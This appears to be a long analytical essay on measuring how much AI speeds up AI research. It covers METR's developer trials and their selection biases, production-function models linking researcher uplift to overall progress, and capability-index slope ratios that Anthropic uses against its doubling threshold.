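| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably helping these developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It thinks the new estimates are too low, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

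More developers now refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The lower pay probably put people off too. The developers who refused were probably those who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish will make work without AI look faster than it is.

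Measuring time had also become harder, because developers had begun to run several AI agents at once. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and with an agent it still takes an hour from start to finish but needs only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs four agents finishes four jobs in that hour. If they record an hour for each job, AI appears to make no difference, and if they record 15 minutes, it appears to make them four times as fast. METR avoided this problem in the analysis of its staff's coding sessions by counting each ten-minute period once, however many agents were running. The employee with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

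Differences in the finished work could also bias the result. Some developers said that the quality of their work, or how much testing and documentation it included, differed when they used AI. Measuring only time understates AI's benefit if it let them add useful tests, and overstates it if it led to worse code.

### How missing tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, or 20 hours in all. With AI, four still take two hours, three take an hour and a half, and three take half an hour:

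(4 × 2) + (3 × 1.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 14 hours

Suppose AI cuts the total time for a developer's ten tasks by 30%, which makes the developer 1.43 times as fast. If the developer leaves the three tasks that gain most from AI out of the trial, the other seven take 14 hours by hand and 12.5 with AI. That is a cut of only 11%, or 1.12 times the speed. Randomising the seven tasks correctly doesn't help, because the trial still measures the speed-up on those seven instead of all ten.

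The trial underestimates the time saved even more when people who would benefit more from AI refuse to take part. If a colleague's 20 hours of work would take 8 hours with AI, AI would cut the pair's combined work from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. Without the colleague, the trial's result is still 11%.

A few extreme tasks can outweigh all the others. If the first developer also had a task like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, all eleven tasks would take 40 hours by hand and 16 with AI, a speed-up of 2.5 times. But the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. In that case the trial misses a large time saving but a smaller gain in value.

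The bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. The 2025 trial suggests that they do, at least roughly, since they could predict which tasks AI would slow down least. METR thinks this selection did not affect most tasks and developers, which would limit the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for estimating how much AI speeds up AI companies.

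### Differences between developers

If AI helps everyone about equally, it matters less who is missing. The 2025 trial is poor evidence that developers really differed, for example because some had learned to use AI well, even though 75% of them were slower with AI and the rest were faster. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, and a rough calculation from the width of METR's interval suggests that chance alone could easily shift one person's result by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. With that much noise, only about 70% of the developers would appear slower even if AI slowed every one of them down by exactly 19%.

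*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, applies meta-analysis to this single trial. Meta-analysis normally combines separate studies and estimates how much their true effects vary after allowing for chance. According to the reanalysis, METR's trial is the best evidence available on developer productivity, and its measurements are unlikely ever to be repeated. The reanalysis also mentions a growing feeling that developers are now at least 50% faster with AI. That may well be true, but METR's participants were also confident that AI was speeding them up.

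### Studies that found gains

Some earlier experiments found large benefits from weaker AI. In a laboratory test, developers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 56% faster. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks when they had an AI assistant. Less experienced developers gained the most. Better AI cannot explain these more favourable results, because the tools were older than those METR tested. Differences in the kind of work, the developers' experience and the way output was measured are more likely reasons.

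More recent evidence comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two command-line AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. Nobody randomised access, so they estimated what the engineers who adopted the tools would have done without them. They divided a sample of engineers who never used either tool into ten groups, then used data from the 461 days before the rollout to build a model that predicted the adopters' output from the groups' daily output. They compared the model's predictions for the next 115 days with the adopters' actual output.

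The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers analyzed the data as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect. The gain lasted through April. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance.

The 24% increase in output is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools, not from AI as a whole, because Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors. Some of the increase may also be smaller pull requests or less valuable work. The early adopters chose to use the tools, and something else might have changed for them at the same time, such as an approaching product launch.

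Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. But engineers with a lot of code to write in a given week have more reason to open a coding tool, and the researchers treat the result as an association. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. This conflict of interest matters because Copilot CLI, a GitHub product, appeared to give about twice the gain of Claude Code.

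Newer models do not always produce a visible gain over slightly older ones. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

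The share of pull requests merged could hardly have risen, because developers were already getting about 95% of theirs merged and nearly always did the merging themselves. The weekly count is a better test because it has no upper limit, but it covers only the week after each upgrade. Hua suspects that people mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would help only after people had learned to give it harder tasks. Hua also cites an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by about 8%.

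These results are hard to combine into one estimate because the studies measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds in every setting.

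### Trials without a willing control group

METR is considering several replacements for its design, and each has a drawback. It could run shorter trials and pay more, since people who would refuse to give up AI for months may accept a week without it. But developers who have not written code by hand for a long time may have lost some of their skill. A trial would then measure how much slower a company would be if it lost AI tomorrow. The progress multiplier compares today's pace with the pace if staff had never had AI and had stayed in practice, so the trial would overstate the gain.

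METR could also go back to assigning fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the ones they don't want to do by hand. But the tasks would be less like the developers' own work, and participants would lack the deep knowledge of a project that seems to have mattered in 2025. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and report in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* that standard libraries of tasks are among the emerging solutions. Researchers could use such a library to repeat the same trial for each generation of AI.

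Another option is to randomise developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers can then choose their tasks freely, and those with AI can run as many agents as they like. However, giving up AI entirely is even harder for those assigned to work without it, so more of them would refuse, and the trial would again be comparing a small number of very different people.

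As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of less formal research, included no new trial of coding speed. There also appears to be no published trial that randomised access to AI for AI research itself. At least 40 of the 246 tasks in the 2025 trial came from machine-learning software, such as the libraries scikit-learn and Transformers, but this was maintenance work. Research would be harder to test because a project can take months and fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and two researchers with the same question may disagree about when they have answered it.

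Even if nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare one AI tool with another. A trial plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments, describes such a comparison for economics research. One group would get feedback on its papers from a general-purpose AI, and the other would get a specialised set of AI research tools. Over two years, the researchers would count the papers each group submits and publishes.

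Speed-ups from comparisons like this can be multiplied if the tasks stay the same. Suppose a set of tasks takes 100 hours without AI, 80 hours with one generation of tools and 50 with the next. The first generation gives a speed-up of 1.25 and the second a further 1.6, for a total speed-up of 2 over no AI. Only the first comparison requires people to work without AI, so researchers could run it once, while people are still willing, and then test each new generation against the last. The calculation fails if the tasks or the people change between trials, because the two ratios then describe different work. It also leaves out the value of tasks that nobody would have included before AI could do them.

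AI companies are in the best position to run such trials. A company could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others, who would keep using the current model. Few people would refuse, since they would give up nothing they already had. The company would learn how much the new model adds for all of its teams, including the heaviest users of AI, who are missing from METR's data. It could also ask the same teams how much faster they felt and compare their answers with the measured speed-up. A month might be too short for people to learn what the new model is good for, and the company would have to decide beforehand what counts as finished work.

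## Converting faster researchers into faster AI progress

A company's progress multiplier depends on both how much faster AI makes its researchers and how much research relies on people rather than chips. Suppose Anthropic's staff do work four times as fast with AI. Overall AI progress might then be about 1.3 times as fast as without AI, which is far below Anthropic's threshold, or slightly more than twice as fast, which is above it.

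### Why twice the labour gives less than twice the progress

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the chips are usually in use. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of a typical month at a leading company, teams try ideas in tiny training runs and repeat the promising ones at larger scales. The teams share chips, so one team's experiments run while another team writes code. If everyone codes twice as fast, the teams have twice as many experiments ready but no more chips to run them on. Some steps, such as large training runs, also take a fixed time however fast people work.

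Further gains also get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to all the research ever done, and that this total normally triples every year, from 1 today to 3 in a year and 9 in two years. Now suppose research effort doubles today, then keeps growing at its old rate. The company adds 4 units in the first year instead of 2, and 12 in the second instead of 6, so the total reaches 5 and then 17. Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year, which would normally take 1.46 years. In the second year it grows only 3.4-fold, which would normally take 1.11 years.

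A single jump in effort therefore speeds up progress for a while, and then the effect fades. In the long-run formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how fast research effort is growing, not on how large it is. To keep the pace doubled in this example, the company would need to increase its effort ninefold every year instead of threefold.

Many calculations leave this effect out because they describe a single moment. They compare a team that has AI with one that doesn't, assuming both have the same algorithms to build on and face equally hard problems.

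### Two formulas for research output

A production function is a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. The square-root formula that Kwa applied to code and other work is one example. For AI research as a whole, the usual inputs are labour and experiment compute.

The simplest choice is a Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L is how many times faster people work than they would without AI, K is the change in experiment compute, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and compute stays the same, every doubling of labour makes research about 1.41 times as fast, however much labour there already is. Scarce compute makes extra labour less useful but never caps research speed.

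The alternative is a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

research speed = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

The elasticity σ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. At a σ of 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research speed however much labour is added. At 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

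With a at 0.55 and experiment compute unchanged, the choice of σ gives these research speeds:

| Elasticity σ | Labour 4x | Labour 40x | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.14 | 7.61 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.40 | 15.4 | no limit |

At a fourfold acceleration, the highest figure is only about 1.4 times the lowest, but at fortyfold it is about seven times the lowest. Data from companies with modest uplift will therefore fit all three rows fairly well, even though the rows imply very different outcomes later.

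Bottlenecks can also arise between research tasks, not only between people and chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a CES function in which tasks are complements, so the tasks only people can do limit the gains from speeding up the others until AI learns to do them. The paper leaves out experiment compute, though it notes that compute could also be a bottleneck.

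### Greenblatt's calculation

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. He thinks research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a ceiling, and he expects the formula to roughly hold when either input increases by up to 30 times.

If labour becomes four times as fast and compute doesn't change, algorithmic research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI help does not speed up. Overall progress is then

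(2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

times as fast. Greenblatt rounds the two results to 2.15 and 1.75. For overall progress to double, algorithmic research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. That range is wide enough to change the verdict:

| Exponent on labour | Research speed at 4x labour | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
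|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

If labour acceleration is 4, whether Anthropic has doubled the pace of progress depends only on the exponent. But Cunningham and colleagues consider 4 very likely an overestimate. Over the same range of exponents, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 gives an overall multiplier of 1.21 to 1.60, and Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 gives 1.09 to 1.24. With either estimate, Anthropic was below its threshold that spring, whichever exponent in that range is correct.

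The two-thirds share of progress attributed to algorithms is also open to question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress while compute grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow 25-fold (5 × 5) a year. That is within Epoch AI's very wide interval of 2 to 50, but well above its best guess of 10. If efficiency grows sixfold, algorithms supply only about 53% of progress. A labour acceleration of 4 would then make overall progress 1.60 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress would take a labour acceleration of about 7.

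Greenblatt's calculation also holds experiment compute fixed, but AI agents need compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Suppose a company gets its fourfold acceleration by diverting a fifth of its experiment compute to AI agents. Research speed is then multiplied by 4^0.55 × 0.8^0.45, or about 1.94, instead of 2.14, and overall progress is 1.63 times as fast instead of 1.76. The loss is small here, but it grows as agents take a larger share of the compute.

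### Anthropic's factor of ten

Anthropic drew a more reassuring conclusion from its survey. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that an uplift of around 4 implied an overall progress multiplier below 2. Greenblatt's central estimate agrees. But Anthropic also estimated that reaching 2 through higher productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40. It argued that productivity doesn't translate directly into progress because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale and because returns to research effort diminish.

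Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, but Greenblatt's model implies one. If an uplift of 40 makes algorithmic research 2.5 times as fast, the exponent on labour is about 0.25 (40^0.25 ≈ 2.5). This is just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. He was very sceptical of the claim and thought a true labour acceleration of 40 would much more than double the pace of progress. At his exponent of 0.55, it would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

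The two sides may mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt means a serial labour acceleration, which applies to everything employees do. Anthropic's figure came from a quick poll, and the system card called it uplift "on individual tasks". The estimates can be reconciled if people's answers exaggerate their acceleration, and do so more as AI improves. An answer of 4 might correspond to a true acceleration of about 1.9, and an answer of 40 to the 5.3 that Greenblatt's model requires. This is quite believable, since 1.9 is between Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic and Kwa's.

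It would also make little difference to the conclusion about April. A low exponent with a true uplift of 4 and Greenblatt's exponent with an acceleration of 1.9 both give an overall multiplier of about 1.28. It would matter a great deal for forecasting, because progress doubles at a labour acceleration of 40 under the first reading and only 5.3 under the second.

Other explanations are possible. "Roughly an order of magnitude" is a loose phrase, and if Anthropic would have accepted an uplift of 20, the exponent would be about 0.31, which Greenblatt finds plausible. Anthropic may also have counted the fading effect of a jump in research effort, which Greenblatt deliberately excludes. Or it may have used a CES function. With Greenblatt's weights and a σ of about 0.55, an uplift of 40 would just double overall progress, while an uplift of 4 would already make it about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic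 would then be closer to its threshold than an exponent of 0.25 suggests, but the final gains needed to reach it would be much harder to achieve.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning, even informally, or to let an outside group review it in private. The request is reasonable because the missing number determines how much warning the company's survey can give. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require a labour acceleration of about 8 to double progress. This isn't far from his 5.3, and modest changes to the constants can account for the difference. For example, his formula gives 7.4 if algorithms supply half of progress instead of two thirds.

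Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was describing its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. If Anthropic was referring to algorithmic research, its labour acceleration would be below 3.5 and its overall multiplier below 1.67 under Greenblatt's model.

### Can research go ten or a hundred times faster?

The disagreement about bottlenecks grows when people forecast much larger accelerations. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI would make coding about 100 times as fast, and estimated that research would then go only about 5 times as fast. They reached this figure by guessing at the separate ways in which plentiful coding labour could stretch a fixed supply of chips:

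| Effect | Multiplies research speed by |
|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project all the chips for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical AI copies | 0.8 to 1 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined estimate was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. Their list is useful because it shows how labour can partly replace compute, but the product of the guesses is less trustworthy. When they applied the same method to an AI that could do all research tasks, they got a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high and forecast 25 instead, relying mainly on surveys.

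*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forecast, argues that even these reduced figures are too high. The forecast compresses more than a century of human research into a few years, with speed-ups that eventually reach 2,000-fold. On a fixed list of tasks, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the original work, or 80 hours of a 2,000-hour working year, still takes as long as before. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is one hour. Developers also collect data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety, and the essay predicts that some of this work will be hard to automate.

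Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that choosing better experiments could make up for slow steps elsewhere. But the essay argues that research has too many different parts for progress in one to make up for delays in all the others. It adds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire long after learning to run them.

The debate in the comments depended on how "superhuman AI researcher" was defined. Kokotajlo and Lifland require it to match the best human researchers while working 30 times as fast, and Greenblatt took this to mean that it would be better than people at basically everything except vision. If no research task is left at human speed, Amdahl's law no longer prevents a large speed-up. The essay's author agreed that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. The objection therefore doesn't apply to AI that meets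 the definition, though AI that good at everything may take longer to build. It still applies to today's companies, whose AI leaves many tasks almost as slow as before.

Compute would still limit AI research even if AI could do every task, because ideas need testing on chips. One commenter contrasted this with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute, and expected it to advance more than 1,000 times as fast if a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed.

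### The slow corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the compute limit from the other side, by asking what would happen if a company had much less labour. They imagine three companies with the same total compute:

- SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than today's median researcher at a leading company, and one week to work.
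- NormalCorp has 4,000 people with the usual mix of ability, and one year.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 people as good as the best researchers today, and 50 years.

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little from its chips, because its staff would barely have time to decide what to run. Greenblatt, the main author of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's results in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so anyone who accepts that guess should expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks limited compute would keep AutomatedCorp's gain small has to explain why adding labour would help so much less than removing it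 would hurt.

One possible explanation is that people lose time whenever they start or switch tasks, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Adding staff also brings diminishing returns, which is why the piece gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people as NormalCorp but gives SlowCorp a fifth as many, rather than a fiftieth. A more serious possibility is that companies already balance their spending on people and chips. A farm with the right amount of water for its land would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much.

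Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance matters much for AI. They point out that researchers now use more than ten million times as much compute as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and that neither labour nor compute has become useless. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. These aliens could use the farming argument to conclude, presumably wrongly, that researchers as fast as humans would hardly help them.

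The history of compute is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size may have changed much less than that supply. If those are the experiments that matter, researchers have never had a period when labour became plentiful while experiments stayed scarce. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that faster labour is nearly worthless, but it isn't an independent estimate of how much faster labour is worth, because the person who chose the exponent of 0.55 also supplied the 10 and the 20 by intuition.

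### Estimates of how far compute limits research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers' wages rose while the price of a given amount of computation fell steeply. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, compute per employee should have risen by a larger factor than the ratio of wages to compute prices. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

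They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so much. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

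With Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold acceleration of labour makes overall progress 1.97 times as fast if σ is 2.58, but does not speed it up at all if σ is 0. The same 27 observations can therefore place Anthropic either almost exactly at its threshold or far below it, depending on what counts as the scarce input.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Later estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

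AI might also reduce the number of full-scale experiments needed. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues list this among the ways around a compute bottleneck, along with methods that rely less on compute and algorithmic advances that need no experiments. Better algorithms alone may not help. They reduce the compute needed for a full-scale experiment, but they also lead companies to train more capable models, which raises the standard for full scale.

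The exponent can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly between people and chips, a 1% increase in either input should raise research output by 1% times that input's share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With an exponent of one third, a labour acceleration of 4 would make overall progress 1.39 times as fast, and doubling progress would take an acceleration of nearly 16. But spending more on salaries mostly adds researchers rather than making them faster, and adding researchers raises output less than speeding them up by the same proportion. The exponent for serial labour acceleration is therefore probably higher than the cost share, which may explain some of the gap between one third and Greenblatt's 0.55.

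Small polls of researchers give mixed support for his figure. Six AI safety researchers told Kokotajlo and Lifland how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute, and estimated 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work, so research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57.

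The agreement with Greenblatt's 0.55 depends on the adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4. The original answer gives an exponent of 0.78. The same six people also said that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this implies that a tenfold cut would slow them to 0.85 of their present speed, rather than the 0.6 they estimated. Their answers fit a σ below 1 better, although six people are too few to establish it.

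In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a more extreme case. They imagined 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, which is a 900-fold increase in labour, while compute kept growing as usual. Their estimates of how much faster overall progress would be ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. The mean is well above Anthropic's threshold of 2, but the lowest estimate is below it.

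Companies could narrow these ranges. The best test would be to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also, more cheaply still, ask its managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the question were about researchers working twice as fast, rather than twice as many researchers, the answers under Greenblatt's constants would be about 1.46 times as much progress for faster researchers, 1.37 times for twice the compute, and 2 times for both. An answer close to 1 for faster researchers would suggest that the company is already short of compute, and that even a large uplift in its surveys is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

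## Measuring progress directly and finding its cause

Surveys and trials measure how much faster people work, but a company needs a disputed formula to convert that into an estimate of how much faster AI is progressing. It can avoid the formula by measuring its models instead. It scores every new model on one scale of capability, plots the scores against time and checks whether the line has become steeper. If the pace of progress has doubled, scores should rise twice as fast. But the company can't tell from a steeper line alone whether the cause is AI, more staff, more chips or one very good idea.

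### Putting every model on one scale

No single benchmark can show progress for long. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

Exam boards face a similar problem when candidates sit different papers, and many use item response theory to solve it. This method estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI applies it to models and whole benchmarks:

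expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score about 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%.

A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch AI used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set both using the WinoGrande benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but a scale with larger numbers. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google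 released in November 2025, scores about 154 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

One objection is that such a scale can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small increase in a benchmark score could reflect a large gain in real capability, or the reverse. If so, "twice as fast" has no clear meaning, because stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve that steepens.

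The objection is correct about real-world usefulness, but gains on the ECI scale can be roughly translated into compute. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Using Epoch AI's central estimate of that relationship, a gain of 0.55 corresponds to multiplying effective compute by e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or about 26. Doubling the slope would mean multiplying it by about 26 × 26, or roughly 700, in a year. "Doubling" has the same sense in Anthropic's policy, where it turns 9 into 81.

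A single number also hides differences between companies. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. An index with many coding tests would therefore favour Anthropic.

### Finding a bend, and finding one that isn't there

Epoch AI looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of the best models, with a computer choosing the date at which the slope changes. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. In its historical data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 per year in April 2024, a ratio of 1.95.

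That near-doubling came when AI could do very little AI research. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained with a new method and which Epoch AI considers the likely cause. A company that treated every doubling of the slope as a sign of self-improving AI would have raised a false alarm in 2024.

Epoch AI also tested its method on simulated data. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none, and in up to 54% with some combinations of noise and observation period. If there were a 20% chance that progress had doubled, and the method never missed a doubling, a positive result would raise that chance only to about 40%. Epoch AI recommends the method for deciding when to investigate further.

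Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for an acceleration on four metrics and found none on one of them, WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic began using a version of this method with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It calls its index the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, because most of the benchmarks in it are internal and its scores can't be compared with the public ones. The calculation has six steps:

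1. Fit the formula to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, treating different settings of the same model as separate models.
2. Keep each Anthropic model's best setting, and drop any model that did not beat all the earlier ones.
3. Plot the remaining scores against time, choose a breakpoint and fit one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.
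4. Repeat this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.
5. Refit the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how much the scores depend on which tests are included.
6. Refit it as of each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a bend when it first appears.

For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6.

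The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only model after that breakpoint. Anthropic announced it two months after Opus 4.6. If it had come out a month later, the slope after the breakpoint would have been about a third lower. The date is also debatable, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic also had too few benchmarks that were hard for Mythos Preview. In the example above, improving from 50% to 52% adds about 0.03 units of capability, or less than three weeks of progress at the usual pace, while improving from 95% to 97% adds about 0.18 units, or almost four months. Near the top of a test, a few faulty questions can therefore shift the estimate by months. Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview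 look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic sees the slope mainly as a way to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if capabilities are not accelerating, AI can't be accelerating them. That holds only if everything else stays the same. If ideas were getting harder to find, or chips scarcer, AI could be speeding up research a great deal without the slope rising, because the effects would offset each other.

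### From points to months

A distance above the trend is easier to interpret as time:

months ahead = 12 × points above the trend ÷ points gained per year

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, so it arrived about five months early. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. That lead is well within the error. Opus 4.7 doesn't affect the slope ratio because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

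"Five months ahead" and "twice as fast" describe the same data but lead to different forecasts. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line, whereas if the pace has doubled, the gap should grow by another 13.6 points every year. Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from its help, so it is weak evidence for a jump, even though it showed Anthropic's other line of models still on the old trend.

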